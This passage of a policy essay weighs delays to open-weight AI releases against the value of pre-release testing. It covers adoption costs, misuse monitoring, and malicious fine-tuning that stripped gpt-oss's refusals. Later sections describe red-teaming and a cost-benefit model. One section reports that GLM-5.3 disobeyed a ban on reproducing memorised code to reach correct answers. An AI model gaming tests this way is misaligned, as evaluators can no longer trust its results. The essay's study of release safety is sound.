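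Distrust does not seem to explain the gap. The *Next-Billion AI Index* (2026) cites a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which about 57 per cent of respondents in emerging economies trusted AI systems, compared with 39 per cent in rich ones. The index describes African users as caring more about whether a tool is useful under tight constraints than about having the most advanced model.

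Cost is one constraint on adopters in poorer countries. The cheapest smartphones in sub-Saharan Africa had a median price of $39 in 2024, according to industry figures in ICTworks' *Small Models and Smartphones Beat Sovereign AI GPU Clusters*. That was about 26 per cent of monthly economic output per person, which implies output of $150 a month. A $20 monthly chatbot subscription would take another 13 per cent. For the poorest fifth of Africans, the phone alone costs 87 per cent of a month's income.

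Hosted AI of a given quality has become much cheaper. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites Stanford University's finding that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A person who cannot afford today's best model may be able to afford one as good in a year or two, even if open-weight releases are delayed by two weeks.

Access to closed services can depend on government approval as well as price. When the US government began to relax its order on Mythos 5, it first approved a set of American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. These restrictions applied to the most advanced models and did not affect the older ones that most people use.

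Availability can matter as much as quality. The Korean site DigitalToday reports that Microsoft concluded people adopted DeepSeek partly because it was available to them, and that adoption was low where other services were well established, as in South Korea and Israel. This supports the argument for cheap and widely available AI. It is weaker evidence for releasing weights quickly, because DeepSeek also offers a free chatbot that people can use without downloading the weights.

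These figures all count people who use AI products, and none separates hosted models from downloaded ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges that few studies have measured the economic effects of advanced open-weight models. Its closest evidence is that more people from Africa, Asia and Latin America are contributing to projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but GitHub links this rise only indirectly to open AI tools. No direct measurement supports the claim that a delay of a few weeks holds back poorer countries, so the claim has to rest on what people in those countries do with weights.

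### Models for smaller languages

Adapting a model to a neglected language is probably the best example. Sunflower, a model for Ugandan languages, is based on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3. Munga (2026) reports in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that Sunflower's developer turned to Google's Gemma for newer work. The smaller Gemma models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run and can fit on a phone. The developer can also train them for speech, which matters where many people cannot read.

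The developer was choosing among small models, and neither the newest nor the highest-scoring was the obvious choice. Other developers have made similar choices. Munga cites more than 150,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Qwen and 83,000 from Google's models. GLM-5.3, which is far too big for most of these developers, had only three fine-tuned versions.

Mozilla's report on open models opens with two small projects. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. In East Africa, farmers point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. A delay that applied only to the largest models would not have affected either project.

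A rule that delayed every open-weight model would delay even the small models that language projects depend on. A developer could voluntarily cause the same problem if it prepared a large model and several small ones together and released none of them until it had tested the large one.

Some language work can continue during any delay because it does not need a new model. Masakhane, a volunteer research group, has built tests for 52 African languages without a national supercomputer, according to ICTworks. Developers can use these tests to check whether a model works in a language such as Yoruba.

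Closed models can improve in neglected languages too. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in Asia to models that handle Asian languages better, and Campus Technology lists South Korea, Thailand and Japan as the countries that moved most. Computer Weekly's *India AI Impact Summit* reports that leading AI companies promised at a New Delhi summit in February 2026 to strengthen testing in under-represented languages. The promise is voluntary, and a company may still neglect a language whose speakers spend little. A local team with a model's weights can adapt it to that language without waiting for the company.

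Hindustan Times' *Two sides to China's open AI proposal* argues that ownership matters most for countries whose languages are not a priority for Californian firms. But it warns that China requires models developed there to follow the state's aims, which is a serious concern if the models will decide on loans or welfare. A country that rejects Chinese models for this reason has fewer alternatives when another developer delays a release.

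### Who has the hardware

Moonshot reportedly recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised processors used for AI, to run Kimi K3. Mistral's examples for Large 4 reportedly use eight. At Goodfire's assumed price of $3 per processor-hour, 64 accelerators cost about $4,600 a day, or $1.7 million a year, and eight cost about $210,000 a year. Newer processors may cost more, and these figures exclude the cost of engineers.

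Even a powerful laptop has too little memory for Kimi K3. New laptops with up to 128 gigabytes of memory can run a model with about 120 billion weights, according to the Atlantic Council. It would take thirteen of them just to hold Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights.

Sharing an installation among many users lowers the cost for each. Horizon 1000 has about $50,000 for each clinic over three years, enough to rent 64 accelerators for 11 days. But if one installation could serve all 1,000 clinics, renting it for three years would cost about $5 million, a tenth of the programme's budget. A ministry or a university network could therefore use a model that no single clinic could afford.

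Adopters need more than money for processors. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews and a survey of 37 people, covering richer and poorer countries, on what an AI system would need to count as a digital public good, meaning open technology that serves development and meets set safeguards. In a foreword, Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, writes that an openly licensed system can remain out of reach because the data, computers and expertise needed to run it are elsewhere. The official body that certifies digital public goods had not yet recognised any AI system.

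The study recommends public computing for fine-tuning and running models, training data in local languages, and local capacity to test and audit. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister, similarly calls for fair access to computing and data, alongside responsible openness, in his foreword to the International AI Safety Report. A country without these resources gains little from receiving weights two weeks earlier.

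Mozilla's survey suggests the same is true for companies. Developers who had tried open models got them into regular use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla blames more on poor tools than on the models' ability. Surprisingly similar shares of developers in South Asia (28 per cent) and North America (26 per cent) said infrastructure or computing costs were an obstacle, but 31 per cent of South Asians complained of a lack of specialised support, against 16 per cent of North Americans. The published figures don't list Africa separately.

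Preparation can hide a delay completely. Commey distinguishes the date on which a user can download a model from the date on which the user can put it to work, and gives Kimi K3 as an example of a release where the two may be far apart. Suppose an adopter needs $p$ days to arrange hardware, which it can do while it waits, and then $w$ days of work with the weights. If the developer delays the weights by $D$ days, the adopter is ready on day

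$$\max(D, p) + w$$

An adopter that needs $p$ days to prepare loses $\max(0, D - p)$ days to a delay of $D$ days. A company with idle servers has a $p$ of zero and loses all 12 days of a 12-day delay. A university that needs 60 days to buy servers loses none, provided it knows the release date and can order them in advance. For the largest models, well-equipped adopters usually lose most directly.

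### How benefits reach people without the hardware

Most small firms will never run a model like K3 themselves, but they can rent it from a company that does. Before the release, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told Scientific American that he expected large platforms such as Databricks to offer K3 once its weights were out. He said this would make available computing capacity that other people had already paid for. A rival host would have been more useful than the weights themselves to the would-be subscribers Moonshot had turned away.

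Third-party hosts meet some of the needs that lead adopters to choose open weights. A customer can choose a host in its own country, switch hosts if one withdraws the model, and look for one that allows legitimate security work. But the customer still has to send its data to another company's server, and a restrictive licence can rule out third-party hosting.

A new open-weight model can gain users within weeks of its launch. Soni and Singh reported in July that GLM-5.2, launched in June, had already climbed the usage charts on platforms such as OpenRouter. A 12-day delay adds substantially to a wait of a few weeks.

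The benefits of a large open-weight model take longer to reach users who need a smaller one. Compressing the large model can be quick, but the result may still be too big for an ordinary server. A developer can instead train a small model on the large one's answers, then test it and adapt it to a task. Training can start before the weights are released if the hosted service's terms allow the developer to collect answers for this purpose. If the whole process takes six months and cannot begin without the weights, a 12-day delay makes the wait about 7 per cent longer.

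*The Open-Weight Paradox* describes open-weight models as the main route to AI for countries without specialised processors, because people there can download a smaller version and adapt it on the servers they have. ICTworks claims that a model with 3 billion weights can beat one with 70 billion on a specific task at about a thousandth of the cost. This is plausible for narrow work such as sorting tuberculosis cases, but it is little evidence of how small models perform on open-ended work. Phones are often a tighter limit. Only 40 per cent of Africans with mobile internet use it on a 4G or 5G smartphone, and ICTworks says the other devices cannot run a useful language model.

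### When adopters are the targets

A release can also harm small firms and poorer countries. If a model is good at finding software flaws, attackers can use the released weights against organisations that are slow to install security updates, as small clinics and town councils often are. A delay can help these organisations, provided someone uses the time to find and fix the flaws.

Suppose a new model reveals a flaw in a piece of software, and the software's maker publishes a fix on day 5. A bank installs it in 3 days and a clinic in 30. If the weights come out on day 0, the bank is exposed until day 8 and the clinic until day 35. If the model's developer gives the software's maker access on day 0 but holds the weights until day 14, the bank is never exposed, but the clinic is still exposed for 21 days. The delay cuts the clinic's exposure by 14 days and the bank's by 8, but leaves the clinic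 with most of its risk. The developer would have to hold the weights for 35 days to protect the clinic fully, and even that would fail against an attacker who already had a comparable model.

The same organisation may therefore want early access to the weights for its work but also want their release delayed for its own protection. Which matters more depends on the model. A clinic gains almost nothing from a short delay to a model that is good at translation and poor at hacking. But it might reasonably prefer a delay for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai held back because of the model's hacking ability.

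Adopters can also be harmed by their own use of a model, because each organisation that has downloaded the weights must notice and install any correction itself. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that open weights permit deployment without supervision, and in Mozilla's survey 24 per cent of developers named maintenance and updates as an obstacle. An organisation with no technical staff may run the first version it downloads for years, so it benefits more than most when the developer finds a fault before release.

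A short wait can also save some adopters work. If Mistral had published Large 4's weights at the preview, before the extra three weeks of training, a small firm might have spent its budget adapting them and had no money left to adapt the better version available 23 days later.

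## What a delay can teach before release

During a delay, a developer can learn what people try to do with a model, what a skilled attacker could turn it into, and whether other available models have caught up with it. The first requires the public to use the hosted model, the second requires private testing, and the third requires only time.

| Source of information | What it requires | What the developer can learn |
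|---|---|---|
| Logs of misuse | Public hosted use | What people attempt on a monitored service |
| Outside red-teaming | Private testing, partly possible through hosted access | Weaknesses the developer's own staff overlooked |
| Harmful fine-tuning by the developer | Private testing with the weights | What an attacker could make of the model after release |
| Vulnerabilities found and patched | Private testing, then time for repairs | How many software flaws the model finds and how fast people fix them |
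| Arrival of comparable models | Only time | Whether a release would still add to what attackers have |

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model cause harm or break its rules, to find weaknesses before an attacker does. Developers can red-team a nearly finished model, and test how it responds to harmful fine-tuning, before they offer it to anyone. Only the misuse logs require a period of closed access, so a developer who uses that period for other tests should be able to explain why it could not have run them earlier.

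### Watching for misuse

The host of a model can search its logs for people seeking help with fraud, malware or weapons. In a short window, it is likely to miss the rare cases that matter most. Suppose that serious attempts occur at random, at an average rate of $r$ per day, and the host recognises a share $d$ of them. The chance that it notices at least one in $D$ days is

$$1 - e^{-rdD}$$

If attempts occur once every 60 days on average and the host recognises them all, it has an 18 per cent chance of catching at least one in 12 days and a 95 per cent chance in 180 days. If it recognises only one in four, the chances fall to 5 and 53 per cent. Finding no attempts in 12 days is also weak evidence that they are rare, because even if the host misses none, that result rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above one attempt every four days.

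A longer window would still leave gaps in what the host learns. Someone planning a serious attack has good reason to avoid a service that records requests, especially if the developer has announced when it will release the weights. The host also would not learn how people will alter the model or what they will do with private copies.

OpenAI watched likely misusers while it withheld the largest GPT-2, because it had no public service to monitor. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company followed websites and anonymous forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but no direct misuse. These people showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. By November, OpenAI had seen talk of using the model for spam and phishing,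 but no code or documentation for doing so.

This was reassuring about amateurs who post in public, but it was much weaker evidence about state-backed groups. Solaiman and colleagues considered those groups the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2 and the hardest to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with it. The public had only the smaller versions until November, so the forums could not show what people would do with the largest one.

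A developer may not get the full delay it planned. In 2022, Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The same paper estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

### Measuring a harm in advance

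OpenAI learned more about GPT-2 from experiments than from the forums. It had feared that people would use the model to write fake news, so Kreps and McCain at Cornell University tested whether readers would believe what it wrote. They gave three versions of GPT-2 the opening of a real *New York Times* article, had each write 20 continuations, and kept the three or four most readable.

Readers found news stories written by the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 credible about 66 per cent of the time. Both larger versions scored about 75 per cent, statistically similar to real articles. This suggests that once OpenAI had published the 774-million-parameter version in August, withholding the largest did little to protect readers from believable fake news.

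Kreps and McCain then ran a second study without choosing the best outputs by hand. The largest version did better than the 774-million version, but the gap was smaller than that between the 774-million and 355-million versions. The largest version's advantage came mainly from its best outputs, not its average ones. In an earlier edition of its report, OpenAI had described the 774-million version as occasionally better than the largest. The additional work corrected that finding but still gave OpenAI little reason to keep waiting.

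OpenAI also studied whether software could recognise GPT-2's writing. A simple classifier told human text from machine text with 88 per cent accuracy when the text came from the smallest version of GPT-2, and 74 per cent when it came from the largest. Guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. A later detector, built on the language model RoBERTa, was about 95 per cent accurate on text from the largest version.

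A detector with 95 per cent accuracy can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags if fake text is rare. If one post in a hundred comes from GPT-2, and the detector misclassifies 5 per cent of both human and machine posts, then out of 10,000 posts it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495. Only about one in six flagged posts would be fake, so a platform could not safely delete posts based on the detector alone.

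Attackers could make detection harder by fine-tuning GPT-2. The accuracy of one of OpenAI's detection methods, which used GPT-2 itself as the detector, fell from 83–85 per cent to 76 per cent when the text came from a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on Amazon reviews. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and got text that consistently matched the ideology of each. An existing detector caught only a small share of this text, but it almost never mistook human writing for machine writing, so even a few flagged posts from one account could justify suspicion.

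Detectors trained on text from the smaller versions of GPT-2 did worse on text from the larger ones, so publishing only the small models would have left outsiders poorly prepared to detect text from the largest. OpenAI partly avoided this in May 2019 by publishing a dataset of outputs from all four versions, including the two it had not yet released. This let outsiders work on detecting the largest model's text without having its weights.

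### Retraining a model to do its worst

Hosted use could not have shown what gpt-oss could do after an attacker retrained it, so OpenAI did the retraining itself. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

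They worked on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models released. Further training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

Researchers trained the model on specialist biology questions and taught it to use a web browser better. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

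The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four in-house biology tests and did worse on the other three. In four more tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model, when both could browse the web.

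The hacking version was trained on 264 puzzles of the kind used in security competitions. Its scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. On harder tests in simulated networks, no model completed any task without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches, rather than a lack of security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them.

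According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company framed the study around its release decision, asking whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the High level and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. An internal safety group reviewed the study and concluded that the model did not reach High even after retraining. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

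Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release. In the main text of their paper, they do not mention the postponements of June and July 2025 or any change to the weights in response to the findings, so it is unclear from that text what the extra weeks achieved. Some of the comparisons were evidently added late, since OpenAI's in-house tests included two rival open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, that came out after SecureBio had finished its tests.

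OpenAI also learned a lesson for later models from the study. The company had roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's early training, hoping to limit dangerous knowledge, but this had apparently made little difference. gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in this way.

Wallace and colleagues admit they may not have found the worst case. Their training sets were small, their software tools were simple, and their hacking puzzles included no real, previously unknown flaws. They also did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss would add beyond those models.

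Judging by GLM-5.3, such a study can miss a great deal. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement to later training. That training more than doubled the model's score on ExploitBench, the test of building working attacks. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another organisation with similar data, skill and computing power might have achieved much the same. Testing GLM-5.2 thoroughly enough to foresee this before its release would have taken nearly as much work as developing the next model.

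### What outside testers add

Thinking Machines Lab ran internal tests of Inkling in addition to the work of its four outside testers. These tests checked what the model knew about weapons and hacking and whether it could use that knowledge. They also covered direct requests for harmful content and misuse of the model's ability to operate software tools. Another set paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, using text, images and audio in 17 languages. These pairs can show whether a model helps with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones.

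The internal test results were similar to those for other open-weight models. The company also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

The company's conclusion that Inkling added little risk depends on which models were already public. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release may look acceptable while the total risk keeps rising. Wallace and colleagues warn of this in their own study and recommend judging the absolute risk as well as the risk a release adds.

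Z.ai also used outside testers. Before launching GLM-5.3, it worked with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with Chinese security companies and laboratories, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026).

CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Z.ai meant to strengthen three safeguards before releasing the weights: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of the training carry over to a downloaded copy. Z.ai also planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users, but it could enforce this only on its own service.

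A copy of the model card from early September, after the release, lists many capability scores but no safety results. Its scores on ExploitBench and on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, are the same as those Z.ai announced on 14 August. Either the two weeks of work did not change these abilities or Z.ai did not publish new measurements. Z.ai may have improved the model's refusals without reporting the result.

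Outsiders published more after the release. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far. NIST, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models, estimated that the model was about four months behind the leading American systems.

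Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 against flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model produced complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash also built a working attack from publicly known flaws, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing, so developers need to test the smaller versions of a model too. Outsiders removed much of GLM-5.3's resistance to harmful requests within about a month of its release.

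Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours mandatory testing, so results from others carry particular weight. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each requiring several dependent steps. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

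Irregular also found that memorised code could distort tests of the model's ability to find flaws. Researchers had planted flaws in open-source code, much of which language models see in training. A model that has memorised the original can compare it with the altered version, which is easier than finding an unfamiliar flaw. Memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed, either by providing an early clue or by supporting something the model had already found.

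In separate tests, Irregular forbade the model from reproducing code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. A developer who checked only the answers would have missed this. The finding matters to adopters who plan to let the model work unsupervised, as well as to anyone worried about attackers.

These results appeared about two months after the weights. Z.ai might have obtained some of them sooner by giving the same testers early access, but two weeks is short for an independent assessment. CAISI finished assessing the earlier GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after that model's release. At that pace, outside testers who started on the day of GLM-5.3's hosted launch would have finished eight days after a 14-day window ended.

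The choice of testers affects what a developer learns. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) notes that testers might appear to risk losing early access if they report unflattering results. It suggests that a neutral board could choose the testers, which might also reveal uses that the developer's own contacts would not try.

### Waiting for comparable models

A developer can sometimes justify a release on the grounds that attackers already have something equally useful. Checking whether they do takes little work, but if they don't, the developer may have to wait months until they do.

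How much a release adds can also differ between related skills. On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 led Kimi K3, whose weights were already public, by only 84.5 to 80.0. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, and no other open-weight model on Z.ai's card scored above 40. A release in August added little to people's ability to find known flaws but much more to their ability to turn flaws into attacks.

The low end of AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking is four months. If a comparable open-weight model takes that long to appear on average, the chance of one appearing in any two-week period is about 11 per cent, so a developer who holds back a leading model for two weeks should not expect a rival to release a comparable one in that time.

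The GPT-2 delay lasted long enough for students at the Technical University of Munich and Brown University to reproduce the model independently. The Munich student decided not to publish, but the Brown group released a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy would no longer work, because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and motivated people could reproduce it. By November, withholding the largest version gave much less protection than it had in February.

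### Time to repair software

A delay can reduce the harm from a release even if the developer learns nothing new about the model, because software makers can use the time to fix flaws in their products.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example, although the model is closed. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. The company limited access to selected organisations. AISI ranks the increases in hacking ability it saw in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from that month, among the largest since it began testing.

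In late August, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's Chrome test. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview therefore had four to five months to find and fix flaws before anyone could download a model with similar ability. The test covers only one kind of task, and Mythos Preview may be stronger at others.

The number of flaws found does not measure the gain in safety, because someone must still confirm each flaw, write a fix and get users to install it. An AI model can speed up the search for flaws far more than it speeds up this work for a volunteer who maintains a program part-time.

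Z.ai's own figures illustrate the backlog. The company said GLM models and its security partners had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. baeke.info (2026) reports that Z.ai's public ledger listed 53 of these as disclosed and 2,383 as under embargo when the weights were still two weeks from release. An embargo keeps a flaw's details secret, usually to give the software's maker time to prepare a fix. Some embargoed flaws may already have had fixes that users were still installing, so 2,383 is not a count of unpatched flaws.

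Published accounts also differ on how serious the flaws were. baeke.info reports 1,097 of medium-to-high severity, while Axios describes more than 1,000 as critical or high. If most were only medium, the urgent part of the backlog was much smaller than Axios's figure suggests.

The total averages about nine flaws per project. A large company might fix nine in a few days, but a volunteer project that fixes one a week would fix only two in a two-week window. The release could also weaken the embargo on the unfixed flaws, since anyone could then use the same model to search the same code. An attacker might not find every flaw that Z.ai's partners had found, but could look for them without the ledger's secret details.

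To help with the repairs, Z.ai announced a programme to audit selected open-source projects and give defenders access to the model. The programme can continue after a release, but attackers can then use the model too.

### Which findings changed a release

OpenAI used its GPT-2 findings to decide when to publish each larger version, and it released the code for its detector with the last one. The evidence that the other delays had any effect is weaker.

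| Release | What the developer learned beforehand | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Little visible misuse, small differences in credibility between the largest versions, imperfect but useful detection | OpenAI went ahead in stages and added a detector |
| gpt-oss | Retraining did not bring the model to OpenAI's High risk level | The findings supported release, with no reported change to the weights |
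| Inkling | No material added risk over existing open-weight models | The findings supported release |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's model card gives no safety results | The card does not show whether a finding changed the weights |

Mistral Large 4's weights changed during its closed window, and Mistral reported better scores. But those scores do not show that a safety finding prompted the extra training, because a developer would want better scores regardless of any safety finding.

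OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is stronger evidence than the others that testing could have affected a release, even though the release went ahead as planned. The company defined a level of danger in advance, then tested whether an attacker could push the model to it. Z.ai may have been equally prepared to change its plans, but without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer found and fixed a serious problem, found nothing, or barely looked.

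## How to weigh the costs against the information

Testing a model before release justifies a delay only if some result would change what the developer does next. The developer might cancel the release, retrain the model or wait for software makers to finish their repairs. If it would publish the same weights on the same day whatever the test showed, the delay makes users wait without making the release safer, although the results may still help with a later model.

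A developer can commit itself by stating in advance what it will do in response to each test result, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss against its High risk level. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), who work at Z.ai and the AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI, propose a general scheme of this kind in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. The scheme sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. The developer publishes a green model's weights in full, restricts or stages the release of a yellow one, and suspends the release of a red one.

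How long a test result is worth waiting for depends on the benefit lost with each day of delay, the harm a hazardous release would do, and how often the test would prevent that harm.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a model's weights would bring the public benefits worth 100, spread evenly over a useful life of 12 months. There is a 2 per cent chance that the model is hazardous. If it is, releasing it does harm worth 1,000, no matter when the release takes place. Immediate release is then worth

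$$100 - 0.02 \times 1{,}000 = 80$$

The developer could first run a test that flags 30 per cent of hazardous models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe ones. The chance of a flag is 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.01, or 1.58 per cent. A flagged model has a 38 per cent chance of being hazardous, so its expected harm is about 380 and the developer should cancel the release. An unflagged model still has a 1.4 per cent chance of being hazardous, but its expected harm is about 14, far below the benefit, so the developer should release it.

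By cancelling flagged releases, the developer cuts the expected harm from 20 to 14 but gives up 1.58 of the benefit, mostly through false alarms. An instant result would therefore be worth 4.42. But each day of waiting costs about 0.27, and after $D$ days the plan is worth

$$98.42\left(1 - \frac{D}{365}\right) - 14$$

This comes to about 81 after 11 days and 76 after a month. Waiting for the test and releasing at once are equally good if the wait is a little over 16 days.

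The break-even point depends heavily on how many hazards the test catches.

| Share of hazardous models flagged | Value of an instant result | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | None |
| 10% | 0.8 | 3 days |
| 30% | 4.4 | 16 days |
| 60% | 9.8 | 37 days |
| 90% | 15.2 | 57 days |

The test in the top row is worthless even if it takes no time, because no result would change the decision. After a flag, the chance that the model is hazardous would be only 9 per cent and the expected harm 93, which is less than the benefit of 100 from release, so the developer should still release the model. False alarms also reduce a test's value. If the 30 per cent test wrongly flagged 5 per cent of safe models instead of 1 per cent, the longest acceptable delay would fall from 16 days to 2.

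A longer test may also catch more hazards. In this example, each extra percentage point of detection is worth about 0.18, so an extra day is justified only if it adds at least about 1.5 points. Suppose testers catch 30 per cent of hazards in 12 days, 60 per cent in 30 days and 70 per cent in 60 days. The 12-day plan is then worth 81.2, the 30-day plan 81.8 and the 60-day plan 75.6. Extending the test from 12 to 30 days is just worthwhile, but extending it to 60 is clearly not. A developer that asks for more time should therefore say what the extra days are likely to reveal, rather than rely on what testing has already found.

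The assumption that the public gets no benefit while it waits may make delay look worse than it is. If a hosted service supplied three-quarters of the benefit and did no harm, the break-even point would move from 16 days to about 69.

The other assumption is that a hazardous model does the same harm whenever it comes out. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) point out in *Technology Speed Limits* that slowing a technology can give people time to reduce its harms as well as to learn about them. In the example, a one-month delay is worse than immediate release if information is its only benefit. The two would be equally good if software makers used the month to cut the harm from a hazardous release by 27 per cent.

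### The option value of waiting

Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the gain from postponing an irreversible choice until more information is available. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the idea with a forest that a country can preserve or clear for farming. The income from farming is fairly predictable, but the value of the forest's species is not. An ordinary comparison weighs clearing the forest now against preserving it for ever, and omits the option of keeping it for now and deciding later.

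A model developer can likewise release now, never release, or wait and then decide. In the example, releasing now is worth 80, never releasing is worth 0, and waiting 11 days is worth about 81.5. The option value is the value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate choice, here about 1.5. *Information and the concept of option value* shows that option value is distinct from the value of the information but cannot exceed it.

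Health economists also subtract the harm of delay from the benefit of further research when they assess new treatments. In an illustration in *Putting the substance in substantial evidence*, two years of further research make a treatment decision more certain for 5,000 later patients and save 435.5 years of good health. The delay loses 127.4 years, leaving a net gain of 308.1. Medical authorities can sometimes approve a treatment while the research continues and change their advice afterwards. But publishing weights is harder to reverse than almost any medical guideline, and *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* notes that withholding approval may be the only option if an adoption decision is hard to reverse.

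According to the OECD chapter, however, delaying an irreversible decision gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. A developer therefore gains little by waiting two weeks for signs of an attack that someone might attempt once in several years.

Developers also learn little by waiting if a harm appears only when people use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that such cases generally favour faster adoption, because people discover the harms sooner and can respond. The argument is stronger when adoption is reversible. A developer can withdraw a hosted service but not published weights, so hosting a model before releasing its weights allows some learning from use without giving up control.

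In economic models that combine learning with irreversibility, gradual adoption tends to be best. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that adoption should start slowly and speed up as society learns about the risks. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a regulator who does not know what a company has learned privately or how far its interests differ from the public's. The regulator gets the best guaranteed outcome by capping the technology's growth and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. Open weights fit these models badly because a developer can expand a hosted service gradually, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them.

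Option value shrinks further when waiting also causes irreversible losses. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate change, where acting early may waste money but acting late allows warming that can't be undone. Delaying a release can lead a firm to abandon a project or make a safety finding arrive too late for the next model, and releasing the weights later doesn't undo these losses. If an equally dangerous model is already available for download, keeping the option to withhold the weights no longer prevents the harm.

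There is little evidence on how large option values are in practice. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which the option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. A survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa suggested that they highly valued learning more before committing. Neither study is strong evidence about AI, but the Costa Rican one is a reason to get the basic estimates of benefit and harm right before refining the option value.

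### Why unequal substitutes matter

Let $p$ be the chance that a model is hazardous, $d$ the share of hazards a test catches, $a$ the chance of a flag, $L$ the model's useful life, $B$ its benefit and $H$ the harm if it is hazardous. As long as the developer would otherwise release at once and would cancel after a flag, the break-even delay is

$$D^* = L\left[1 - \frac{1 - p\,d\,H/B}{1 - a}\right]$$

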